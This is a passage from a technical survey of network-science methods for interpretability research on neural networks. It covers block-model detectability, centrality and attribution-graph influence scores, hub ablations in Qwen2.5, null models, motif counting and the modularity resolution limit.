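Thresholding can also remove so many edges that no method can find the groups. Suppose a graph has *n* nodes in two groups of equal size, with an edge probability of *a*/*n* within a group and *b*/*n* between groups. A node then has an average of *a*/2 edges to its own group and *b*/2 to the other, so the mean degree is (*a* + *b*)/2. In very large graphs, an algorithm can do better than guessing only if

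((*a* − *b*)/2)² > (*a* + *b*)/2

*Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues, 2011) predicted this limit with methods from statistical physics. *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) completed the proof with an efficient algorithm that works whenever the condition holds.

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, the mean degree is 3 and the left side is 4, so the groups are detectable. With *a* = 4.5 and *b* = 1.5, the mean degree is still 3 but the left side is 2.25, so no algorithm can find the groups better than chance, even though nodes have on average three times as many edges to their own group as to the other. Ordinary spectral clustering can fail even above the limit, because a few nodes of unusually high degree distort the eigenvectors.

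The limit also changed how researchers interpret a standard benchmark. Newman and Girvan's test graphs have four equal groups and a mean degree of 16. Researchers had expected the groups to be detectable whenever nodes have, on average, more than four edges to their own group, and they blamed the algorithm when it failed to find them. Decelle and colleagues calculated that in large graphs, no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing unless nodes average more than seven such edges.

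This result does not apply to full weight matrices because it assumes that the mean degree stays fixed as the graph grows. In a full matrix, each unit has an edge to every unit in the next layer, so its degree grows with layer width, and wider layers provide more evidence about each unit. The result also concerns which edges exist, but all permitted edges exist in a full weight matrix, so the information is in the weights.

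The detectability limit can matter after thresholding. If nodes have three times as many edges within their group as outside it, two groups are detectable only when the mean degree is above 4. A cutoff that lowers the mean degree from 12 to 3 without changing this ratio would make the groups undetectable. A cutoff helps only if strong edges fall within groups sufficiently more often than weak edges do.

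The pruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues are far from this danger. With 256 neurons per layer and a tenth of the weights left, a neuron between two hidden layers has about 51 edges on average. At that mean degree, two equal groups would be detectable if at least about 57% of edges were within the groups, compared with 79% at a mean degree of 3. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem applies to very large graphs without layers.

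### Block models and language models

No SBMs of language-model neurons or features seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026, which makes this the least used of the four families. Shilov and colleagues instead used the Leiden algorithm at several resolutions on their graph of Llama neurons. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells, also used Leiden and found 141 groups of features that tend to be active together in the model Geneformer.

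One likely reason is that both studies link parts that are active or influential together. Such graphs can have edges within a layer, so searching for dense groups makes sense. With counts from ten million prompts, even tiny differences between neurons would also be statistically significant, so an SBM might return far more groups than anyone could study. Graph size is probably not the obstacle, since Peixoto describes SBM software that can handle up to 100 million edges.

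SBMs are probably better used on graphs of weights or attributions, where parts with the same role may have no edges to each other. Researchers could fix the layers in advance, keep the edges' signs, and choose the number of groups within each layer by minimizing description length.

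## Ranking parts by centrality

Clustering divides a graph into groups. A researcher who only wants to know which parts to study first can instead rank them with a centrality measure, which scores each node by its position in the graph. Network scientists designed most of these measures for graphs in which something travels, such as parcels, rumours or people browsing the web. Each measure assumes that things travel in a particular way, and signals in a neural network fit some of these assumptions much better than others.

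### Five measures and the flows they assume

Degree measures only a node's direct connections, so using it requires no assumptions about longer routes. In a weight graph, rescaling a neuron changes degree, as described earlier. In a correlation graph, degree counts relationships that may involve no signal.

A node's betweenness centrality is the sum, over every pair of other nodes, of the share of shortest paths between them that pass through it. This measure suits things like parcels, which take one route, usually the quickest. But a neuron's activation travels along all its outgoing edges at once, and the longer routes also contribute to the result. In a graph of virtual weights, every neuron has a direct edge to every neuron in later layers. If edges are directed and path length is the number of edges, every shortest path is a single edge, so every node has a betweenness of zero.

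PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, scores each node by the share of time a random walker spends there. The walker follows edges, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight, and occasionally jumps to a random node. Because the walker can only be in one place at a time, a node with 100 equal outgoing edges passes a hundredth of its score along each. A neuron instead sends its full activation along all its outgoing edges, and nothing in a neural network corresponds to the random jumps.

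Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores:

*x*ᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. This amounts to counting very long walks, where a walk is any sequence of edges, including one that returns to the same node. In a layered network, a signal passes through each layer once, so there are no very long walks. If the edges keep their direction, every eigenvalue is 0 and the formula divides by zero. If the researcher ignores direction, the score counts walks that bounce back and forth between layers, which no signal does.

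Eigenvectors can also mislead when the nodes are tokens. An attention head gives each token weights that add up to 1 over itself and the tokens before it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) shows that the eigenvector for each token's long-run share of attention always assigns all of it to the first token, whether the head is trained or random. Li also used eigenvalues to predict how much of the difference between token positions survives repeated attention. After GPT-2's 12 layers, about 30 million times as much survived as predicted, because eigenvalues describe the result of infinitely many steps. This calculation leaves out the residual stream, but even when it was included, the prediction was too low by a factor of about 300.

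Katz centrality counts walks of every length but discounts the long ones. Its scores are the row sums of

α*A* + α²*A*² + α³*A*³ + … = (*I* − α*A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Each entry of *A*ᵏ adds up the products of the weights along every *k*-step walk between two nodes. The discount α must be small enough for the sum over *k* to converge.

Katz centrality is the centrality measure that most closely matches a neural network. If all neurons were linear, the total effect of one neuron on another would be the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. Katz's formula gives exactly this sum if α, the factor applied at each step of a path, is 1 and the weights keep their signs. A ReLU breaks the match by blocking every path through an inactive neuron. An attribution graph largely avoids this problem because it includes only features active on one prompt.

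### The influence score in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use a score of this type to decide which nodes of an attribution graph to show. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to 1. In the resulting matrix *A*, the entry *A*ⱼᵢ is the share of node *j*'s input that comes from node *i*.
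3. Calculate *B* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, which equals *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + ….
4. For each node *i*, add up *B*ⱼᵢ over the possible output tokens *j*, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

This is Katz centrality with α = 1, except that it counts only the paths that end at an output token. Without a discount, the sum could be infinite in a graph with cycles, but an attribution graph has none because every edge leads to a later layer. The 18-layer model has transcoder features in 17 layers, so its longest possible path runs from an input token through 17 features to the output and has 18 edges. All powers of *A* above the eighteenth are therefore zero, and the sum needs no terms beyond that power.

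The score also has a simple interpretation as a random walk. Suppose a walker starts at an output token and keeps stepping back to one of the current node's inputs, with probabilities equal to their shares. A node's score is then the probability that the walker passes through it. (The published pseudocode multiplies *B* by the output probabilities on the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero.)

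To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues keep the highest-scoring nodes that together make up about 80% of the total score. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the score of the node it leads to, and keep the edges that make up about 98% of that total. The number of edges typically falls by a factor of about 500. They chose these thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary. The percentages don't measure shares of the output, because a path through ten features is counted ten times in the total.

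Many researchers now rely on this score. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that uses the same pruning algorithm on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also run it through a website without writing code.

### Paths that cancel

As in weight graphs, absolute values hide cancellation, so a node with no net effect can get a high score. Suppose feature S activates features P and Q, which have no other inputs. P adds 5 to the output, Q subtracts 5, and a separate feature T adds 1, so the output is 1. The absolute weights into the output are 5, 5 and 1, so P, Q and T get shares of 5/11, 5/11 and 1/11. S supplies all the input to both P and Q, so its score is 5/11 + 5/11 = 10/11, even though its effects through P and Q cancel.

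| Feature | Influence score | Output after ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.91 | 1 (unchanged) |
| P | 0.45 | −4 |
| Q | 0.45 | 6 |
| T | 0.09 | 0 |

S has the highest centrality score, but ablating it does not change the output because its two paths cancel. The scores of P and Q are easier to defend, since ablating either one alone changes the output by 5. T has the lowest score, although it accounts for the entire net output.

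Pruning can make this worse. The published rule adds nodes in order of score as long as their combined score stays within 80% of the total. S and P together have 71%, and adding Q would bring this to 95%. The pruned graph therefore contains S and only one of P and Q, so S appears to either strongly promote or strongly suppress the output, depending on which is kept. Real graphs have far more nodes, so a tie at the threshold matters less, but pruning can still keep one side of a conflict and remove the other.

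Keeping the signs would give S a score of zero, but would also hide the conflict between P and Q, which a researcher may want to see. Absolute values are therefore a reasonable way to decide what to display, but a poor estimate of the effect of ablating a node whose paths have opposite signs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence score on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in turn and measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. The score predicted these effects better than a feature's direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation. Cancellation is therefore not common enough to make the score useless. But the test compared logarithms across all features, so it mainly shows that the score separates large effects from tiny ones. The score could still be badly wrong for some individual features.

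### Hub neurons in Qwen2.5

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied degree, the simplest centrality measure, to activation graphs from several families of language models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They ran a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and recorded the activation of every neuron in one layer at each token. The edge between two neurons is the Pearson correlation of their activations across the tokens.

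Each "neuron" in these graphs is one number in the residual stream, not an MLP neuron, as the word usually means. The graphs have 896 nodes per layer for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter model. These match the residual stream widths given in *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), which lists 4,864 and 13,824 neurons for the MLPs. Setting a node to zero erases everything that earlier layers have written to it.

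The graphs contain a lot of information about how well the model performs. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a small network given only the correlations between neurons explained 91% of the variance in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Networks given activations explained about 40%. The comparison gives the graph an advantage, because a correlation matrix for 896 neurons has about 400,000 different entries.

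Zheng and colleagues then looked for hubs, the neurons with the highest degree. In the two smallest models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs in the average graph were also hubs for every individual text. To test whether the models depend on their hubs, the team disabled 1% of the neurons in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by holding those neurons at zero for every token. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

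Disabling random neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and disabling the neurons with the highest activation reduced it by at least 20%. Disabling the hubs reduced it by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8%, from the smallest model to the largest.

These are almost certainly relative drops, not percentage points. Another experiment in the paper implies that the 1.5-billion-parameter model normally answers about 60% of the questions correctly. Losing 57.5% of that leaves about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. The larger drops in larger models may therefore mean only that those models started with higher scores and ended up guessing too. A model that guesses on every subject has stopped working, so its scores give little indication of what the hubs contributed.

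Zheng and colleagues do not report two controls: replacing the hubs' activations with their average values instead of zero, and disabling random neurons whose activations vary as much as the hubs' do. Choosing neurons by activation only partly substitutes for the second control. They do not say how they combined activations across tokens or whether they counted large negative values, and a neuron with one very large value in a long text can have an ordinary average.

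### Three readings of a hub

A hub might carry information, meaning that its value varies with the text and later layers use that variation. It might have the same value for every text, which later layers rely on. Or it might correlate with many other neurons without later layers using it.

A single token can make a neuron a hub in a network built from correlations. Suppose a text has 400 tokens and every neuron's activation is independent noise with a variance of 1. On the first token only, ordinary neurons get an extra 10 and one exceptional neuron gets an extra 1,000. Two ordinary neurons then correlate at about 0.20, while the exceptional neuron correlates with each of them at about 0.45. The exceptional neuron has more than twice the degree of an ordinary one, but without the first token all these correlations would be close to zero.

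Language models do contain such values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few positions in the residual stream hold values thousands of times larger than the median, usually on the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports them in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models from an early layer until nearly the end, including the middle layers that Zheng and colleagues ablated. The affected positions become large together and in nearly fixed ratios, so they are strongly correlated.

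Researchers disagree about where these values occur in Qwen2.5. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 98% of tokens in the vocabulary trigger them in first position but rarely do so elsewhere, whereas *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them on every token. The difference matters because Pearson correlation subtracts each neuron's average, so a large value could create a hub if it occurs on one token but not if it is the same on every token.

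The damage in the Qwen2.5 experiment shows that at least one of the hubs affects later layers, since disabling neurons that later layers don't use would do no harm. But most of the hubs may still merely correlate with other neurons. The disabled 1% contained about nine neurons in the smallest model and 51 in the largest, and one or two of them may have caused nearly all the damage.

### Why the damage does not settle it

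Ablating a neuron to zero can do as much damage when the neuron is constant as when it carries information. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(*x* + *h* − 10), where *x* varies between 0 and 5 and *h* is always 10. The later neuron then outputs *x*. Setting *h* to zero makes that output always 0, which removes all information about *x*, even though *h* carried no information. Holding *h* at its average of 10 would change nothing.

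Sun, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2. Setting four massive activations to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model reduced its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations also did no harm.

The likely reason is that a massive value dominates the length of its token's vector. When the next layer rescales the vector, the other numbers shrink almost to nothing, so the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text. Many attention heads attend to this token by default. When Li held three such positions in Llama-3-8B at fixed values, this attention pattern disappeared.

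Some models depend less on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models, though not on Qwen. Zeroing the massive activations raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to over 18,000, but raised Phi-4's only from 6.08 to 6.23. Replacing them with their average values left perplexity unchanged in both models.

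A follow-up to the Qwen2.5 experiment has the same ambiguity. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take both images and text, and again found that zeroing the neurons with the highest degree did more damage than zeroing those with the highest activation. Scaling a few hubs up reduced accuracy about as much as scaling them down, and the paper concludes that hubs have to stay within a narrow range. This result would be expected if later layers rely on a constant, but distorting an informative signal in either direction could also do harm.

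The best evidence that neurons in these graphs carry information comes from a different experiment, in which Zheng and colleagues held individual neurons of the smallest model at fixed values between −2 and 2. Fixing one of them changed 3.57 times as many answers on science and technology questions as on social science questions. However, they picked this neuron after searching through many others, and they do not say that it is a hub.

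A better test would replace each hub's activation with its value from an unrelated text, at the same token position. This preserves any constant but removes information about the current text. Accuracy would survive if the hubs mainly carry constants and collapse if they carry information. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related replacement in Qwen2.5-32B, because both zeros and averages can give a neuron a value it would never normally have. In that study, all three methods identified the same groups of neurons as mattering more, so the choice of ablation does not always change the conclusion.

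Replacing hubs with their averages would also work, but only with a separate average for the first token. If a neuron is at 8,000 on the first of 500 tokens and near zero on the rest, its overall average is about 16, and using that average would remove the constant almost as completely as setting the neuron to zero. Owen and colleagues calculated separate averages for this reason. As another precaution, Shilov and colleagues leave a set of "always on" neurons in place when they test subsets of a community's neurons.

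## Choosing a null model

To claim that a trained network has more community structure than chance would produce, a researcher compares it with a null model, a family of random graphs that keep some properties of the network's graph and scramble the rest. If the network scores higher on community structure than nearly all of these graphs, the properties they keep cannot explain its score. Any scrambled property still might, including an uninteresting one such as a few neurons having very large weights. The claim is therefore meaningful only if the researcher specifies which properties the null model keeps.

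### Five nulls for a neural network

| Null model | Keeps | Scrambles |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Layers and their widths | Everything that training changed, including the sizes of the weights |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Layers and the list of weights in each matrix | Which neurons each weight connects, and therefore each neuron's degree |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each neuron's degree | Which neurons have edges, and the order of the layers |
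| Degree-preserving rewiring within each pair of layers | Layers and each neuron's incoming and outgoing degree | Which neurons in adjacent layers have edges |
| Training on random labels | Architecture and training method | The relation between inputs and correct answers |

To rewire an unweighted graph, a researcher repeatedly picks two edges, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and replaces them with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*. Each node keeps its number of edges, but the new edges may run within a layer or skip several layers unless both original edges connect the same pair of layers. In a weighted graph, one can add a small amount to the weights of *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* and subtract it from those of *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*. This keeps the total edge weight at each of the four nodes but changes the list of weights.

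According to *A Path Already Walked*, any null model for a transformer graph should preserve the architecture, density, degrees and layer order. Rewiring within each pair of layers comes closest to this. Training on random labels differs from the other null models because it produces a second trained network to compare with the first.

### One partition, four verdicts

Suppose an MLP has 256 inputs, 256 hidden ReLU neurons, 256 outputs and no biases, and every weight is 1. It has no communities, and the lowest possible n-cut for two groups is 1. If we multiply the incoming weights of ten hidden neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10, then do the opposite to ten others, the network still computes the same function.

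A clustering method can now group the inputs with the ten neurons that have large incoming weights, group the outputs with the ten that have large outgoing weights, and split the other 236 hidden neurons evenly. This partition has an n-cut of 0.71, which looks like a discovery under three of the nulls:

- In a freshly initialized network with normally distributed weights, no division into two groups has an n-cut below about 0.92.
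- Shuffling the weights within each layer spreads the large weights over all the hidden neurons, and the limit is then roughly 0.86.
- Rewiring that ignores the layers gives this partition an n-cut of about 1.

Rewiring connections within each pair of layers gives an n-cut of exactly 0.71 every time. The weight between the two groups is the total incoming weight of the hidden neurons grouped with the outputs plus the total outgoing weight of those grouped with the inputs, and this null model keeps both totals fixed. The low n-cut comes entirely from 20 neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are unbalanced.

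Filan and colleagues relied mainly on the within-layer shuffle, so differences in degree could explain some of their positive results. They did not try rewiring that keeps each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight fixed.

### Stronger nulls on trained image classifiers

Their small convolutional networks appear more clusterable after training, with lower n-cuts, when compared with untrained networks (a weak null), but not when compared with shuffled copies of themselves (a stronger one). The n-cuts were between 10.90 and 10.95 before training and averaged 10.46 after training on digits and pruning, but the shuffled copies scored even lower (10.03). Changes in the sizes of the weights, including the many zeros from pruning, are enough to explain the drop.

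For some pruned MLPs, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights. This keeps the pattern of edges, and so the number of edges at each neuron, but not the total weight of those edges. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these copies, so the pattern of edges does not fully explain the difference between trained and fully shuffled networks. But the copies had lower n-cuts than the fully shuffled networks, especially for networks trained with dropout, so part of that difference comes from which edges survived pruning.

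The comparison with random labels is less encouraging, because MLPs that memorized random images were about as clusterable as those that learned a real task. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, compared with 8.88 for digits and 8.69 for clothing. The comparison is imperfect, since the images were also random and the training schedule was different. Training on the real images with shuffled labels would better isolate the effect of the task.

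### High modularity in random graphs

Early studies often took high modularity as evidence of communities, on the unstated assumption that random graphs have low modularity. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that random graphs can have high modularity. One of their examples is a random graph with 200 nodes and a probability of 0.02 for an edge between any two. A random division of this graph into seven equal groups puts about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that at least one typically puts about 36 edges inside each group. That division has a modularity of about 0.49, well within the range that Newman and Girvan reported for networks with strong communities.

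This also means that the researcher must search for the best partition in each random graph. Comparing the best partition of the real graph with random partitions of the same graph is far too easy a test. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) shows that random partitions of any graph into a fixed number of groups have an average modularity below zero, and warns that this comparison is likely to give a false positive.

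In large random graphs with mean degree *k*, modularity is of order *k*^(−1/2). Reichardt and Bornholdt conjectured this in 2006, and McDiarmid and Skerman proved it in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018). Making a graph 100 times denser therefore reduces its chance modularity by a factor of about 10. An older heuristic estimate by Guimerà and colleagues, *k*^(−2/3), incorrectly predicts a factor of about 22. A researcher who extrapolates the older formula to dense graphs will set the baseline too low and find too many communities.

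Chance modularity also depends on how unequal the degrees are. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* reports that results for several types of random graph fall on one curve when modularity is divided by the ratio of the average of √*k* to the average of *k*, where *k* is a node's degree. This ratio is 0.14 if every node has degree 50, but 0.11 if half the nodes have degree 2 and half have degree 98, although the mean degree is the same. A null model with equal degrees would therefore set too high a baseline for a graph with a few dominant nodes.

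None of these formulas accounts for layers. The eight-layer calculation showed that a layered network can have high modularity even without random fluctuations, so a researcher should generate layered random graphs instead of using a formula.

### Correlation matrices need their own null

Activation graphs built from correlations pose a different problem. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what the chance term in modularity, *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*, means for them. Scale each neuron's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let *S* be the sum over all neurons. If each neuron's correlation of 1 with itself counts towards its degree, then

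*k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* = Corr(*i*, *S*) × Corr(*j*, *S*)

A pair of neurons raises modularity only if its correlation exceeds this product. If all neurons were independent, the expected correlation would be zero.

The difference matters most when groups have unequal sizes. Suppose 90 of 100 neurons form two halves, with correlations of 1 within each half and 0.95 between them. The other ten neurons have correlations of 1 with each other and 0 with the rest. The chance term for two neurons among the 90 is about 0.96, which is higher than the correlation between the halves, so maximizing modularity separates them. For two of the other ten neurons, the chance term is 0.01.

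Rewiring a correlation graph does not give a suitable null model, because correlations constrain each other. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) notes that a symmetric matrix of random numbers between −1 and 1 is almost never a possible correlation matrix unless it is small. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Strong correlations therefore tend to form triangles, which rewiring breaks up. A correlation graph can look more clustered than its rewired copies for this reason alone.

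MacMahon and Garlaschelli instead take their null model from random matrix theory. For *N* independent neurons recorded on *T* tokens, sampling noise alone produces correlation matrix eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(*N*/*T*))². The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 values per token in its residual stream, so the limit for a text of 1,024 tokens is about 3.75. The method removes components with eigenvalues below this limit, which may be noise, before looking for communities.

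A null model can also remove the component with the largest eigenvalue, which often reflects something that affects every node. In data on 445 stocks over 2,500 days, noise alone would produce eigenvalues up to about 2, but the largest was about 175 because most stocks rise and fall with the market. In a language model, extreme values on the first token could have the same effect. Removing this component leaves communities whose members move together relative to the rest.

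The noise limit assumes that successive measurements are independent, but a neuron's activations on neighbouring tokens are not. Shuffling each neuron's activations across tokens, as MacMahon and Garlaschelli did with stock returns, cannot test this assumption, because shuffling removes the dependence between neighbouring tokens. A researcher can instead shift each neuron's activations along the text by a different random number of tokens, moving those that run off the end to the start. This keeps nearly all of the dependence within each neuron but breaks the links between neurons, so the largest eigenvalue after shifting is a more realistic noise limit. MacMahon and Garlaschelli concede that the largest component does not always represent a common influence, and that removing it can distort the rest.

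The choice among such nulls can decide the result. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested one null on matrices designed to contain no communities and found "significant" communities in all of them. Another null, from MacMahon and Garlaschelli, gave no significant communities in any of five real datasets.

### Counting motifs

A motif is a small pattern of edges that occurs more often in a graph than in its null model, so which patterns count as motifs depends on the null model. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (Zambra, Maritan and Testolin, 2020) looked for motifs in MLPs and found that learning shapes the final pattern of connections, but that the initial weights can strongly bias it. A motif in a trained network may therefore be left over from initialization, so researchers should count motifs before training as well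 as after.

The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which A has edges to B and C, and B has an edge to C. It cannot occur in the weight graph of an MLP, because the edge from A to C would have to skip a layer. Attribution graphs do have edges that skip layers, and two invented examples show how easily a poor null model can make their feed-forward loops look significant.

In the first, 100 nodes have a fixed order, and each node links to each later node with probability 0.2. The graph has about 1,294 triangles, all of them feed-forward loops. A null model that keeps the edges but randomizes their directions turns a quarter of the triangles into cycles, leaving about 970 feed-forward loops with a standard deviation of 16. The real count therefore has a z-score of 21, although the graph is random apart from the direction of its edges.

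In the second example, the null keeps all edges pointing forward, but feed-forward loops still appear overrepresented. The graph has six layers of ten nodes. Between any two of the first three layers, 60% of the possible edges exist, and between all other pairs of layers, 10% do. The edges are otherwise random. The graph has about 280 feed-forward loops on average, while spreading the same number of edges evenly over all pairs of layers gives about 160, so the z-score is about 10. The excess disappears if the null also keeps the density between each pair of layers.

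An informal 2026 analysis of 99 attribution graphs, which an online forum rejected automatically, seems to have made the first mistake. It reports an average z-score of about 26 for feed-forward loops, against a null that supposedly keeps all edges pointing forward. But it reports that patterns with two-way edges are far rarer than in the null, with average z-scores of −15 to −17. If all edges pointed forward, neither the real graphs nor the random ones could contain two-way edges, so the standard deviation would be zero and the z-scores would be undefined. The random graphs must therefore have included backward edges, which could explain some or all of the excess of feed-forward loops.

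### Rubinov's critique of network neuroscience

Neuroscientists have made similar mistakes for years, according to Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (*eLife*, 2023). He argues that studies often test a new feature of brain networks against a "strawman" null that omits well-known features. If the known features already imply the new one, the test is almost certain to succeed, and the study explains the same structure twice. For example, a network with modules and some highly connected nodes will usually also have a "rich club", a group of highly connected nodes with many links to each other. A null without modules makes the rich club look like a separate discovery.

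Rubinov illustrates this with a toy brain network and an invented feature, a "controllable core". The network scores 3.02 on this feature, significantly more than random networks with the same degrees, which have a median of 2.72 (*p* < 0.01). When the random networks also have the same modules, their median rises to 3.00 and the difference is no longer significant (*p* = 0.36). A null model that preserves only degrees can therefore be too weak when the known structure includes modules.

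He then read 235 articles from ten leading journals. About 61% used a network model of the brain, and 56% of those contained at least one such circular test. He extrapolated from this sample to estimate that the problem affected more than 3,000 studies in ten years. The estimate is rough and rests on his own reading of each article. He did not assess how often the circular test mattered to a study's main conclusion.

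The criticism applies to neural networks, but the remedy is harder to carry over. Rubinov wants researchers to test each new feature against a benchmark model that includes everything already known to matter. For the cortex, he includes modules and degrees. Researchers have not agreed on a benchmark for neural networks, where modules are usually the feature being tested. A reasonable benchmark would at least preserve the layers, the sizes of the weights, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing degree. For claims about hubs or rich clubs, it should also preserve the communities.

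A null model can also preserve too much of the original network. Training may give a neuron large weights because it does something important, and a null that fixes degrees makes those weights part of the baseline. A null that keeps every edge can never be rejected, because it is identical to the original network. If a score doesn't differ from those under a strict null, the fixed properties are enough to produce it, but the test doesn't show whether those properties came from learning something useful.

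Rubinov also replies to critics that strict tests are worth the time they take. Sampling random networks with many fixed properties can be slow or even impossible, but he argues that researchers currently spend almost no time on it compared with collecting data. This defence is stronger for MLPs, where rewiring one pair of layers at a time takes little computation.

### Lessons from a microprocessor

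Rubinov draws on *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. The paper tested whether the methods could recover what the engineers know.

Rejecting a weak null model can reveal little about a system. Jonas and Kording compared the joint activity of 64 transistors in a microprocessor with a shuffled version, and found that independence predicted the joint activity badly, even though most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated. That result was correct, but it revealed nothing about how the chip processes information.

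Clustering did somewhat better. Other researchers had applied an algorithm to part of the wiring diagram, and it sorted the transistors into types. One type stored digital states, two consisted mostly of inverters, and another controlled how certain registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording call the result "superficially impressive", since the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups don't explain how the chip works. Still, several groups match real differences in role, which is some evidence that clustering can help researchers decide where to look.

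They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, but calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because each performs a simple operation that only one of the games happened to need.

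Jonas and Kording caution against generalizing from chips to brains, which are noisier, far more parallel, and products of evolution. Trained neural networks resemble the chip in that researchers can record and change every part. One of the study's main limitations was that the games did not allow the chip to perform a single operation over and over, which Jonas and Kording suggest would have made removing transistors more informative. With a language model, researchers can avoid this limitation by choosing thousands of prompts that all require the same operation.

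## Setting the resolution and checking stability

The size of the communities a method finds depends on its settings or, for modularity, on a scale built into the formula. The communities can also change with the random seed, the prompts and the training run. A researcher who clusters a model once, at one setting, cannot tell which communities would still appear under a different choice.

### The resolution limit

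Modularity maximization can miss small communities in a large graph, even though it seems to choose the number of communities by itself. Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* derives this limit by working out when merging two communities raises the modularity *Q*.

Suppose the communities have total degrees *K*₁ and *K*₂, and the edges between them have a total weight of *w*. Merging them adds *w* to the weight inside communities, which raises *Q* by *w*/*m*. It also replaces *K*₁² + *K*₂² in the chance term with (*K*₁ + *K*₂)², which lowers *Q* by 2*K*₁*K*₂/(2*m*)². The total change is

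Δ*Q* = *w*/*m* − *K*₁*K*₂/2*m*²

Merging two communities raises *Q* if the weight between them, *w*, is greater than *K*₁*K*₂/2*m*, the weight expected by chance. A single edge of weight 1 is therefore enough whenever *K*₁*K*₂ is below 2*m*. In a large graph, the expected weight between two small communities is so low that one edge exceeds it.

For example, suppose 30 cliques of five nodes each form a ring, with one edge between neighbouring cliques. Each clique has 10 internal edges and a total degree of 22, and the graph has 330 edges. With each clique as its own community, *Q* = 300/330 − 30 × (1/30)², or about 0.876. Merging neighbours in pairs gives 315/330 − 15 × (1/15)², or about 0.888. The worse partition scores higher because 22 × 22 = 484 is less than 2*m* = 660. In a ring of 20 cliques, 2*m* is 440, and the correct partition scores higher. Whether two cliques count as one community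 therefore depends on how many other cliques the graph contains.

In a graph with 10 million edges, modularity maximization would merge two equal groups joined by one edge if each had a total degree below about 4,470. A fully connected group of 60 neurons has 1,770 internal edges and a total degree of 60 × 59 = 3,540 before the joining edge is counted, so two such groups would be merged. With 100 edges between the groups, the threshold would be ten times as high.

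Fortunato and Barthélemy also maximized modularity a second time inside each community of five real networks. The number of communities rose from 4 to 15 in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and from 9 to 57 in a network of yeast genes. All the smaller groups still had more internal edges than chance predicts for the whole network. But they warn that this procedure is unsafe. Even a random graph has divisions with high modularity, so a second round will usually produce further splits.

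Some dense weighted graphs are not subject to the resolution limit. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) modifies the ring of cliques by spreading each clique's outgoing weight evenly over all the others. With 30 cliques, the weight between any two is then 2/29, or about 0.07, while the weight expected by chance is 0.73, so merging cliques never raises modularity. A graph that keeps every correlation may be closer to this case than to the ring, but a cutoff that leaves only a few strong edges between groups could bring the limit back.

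### A resolution parameter for modularity

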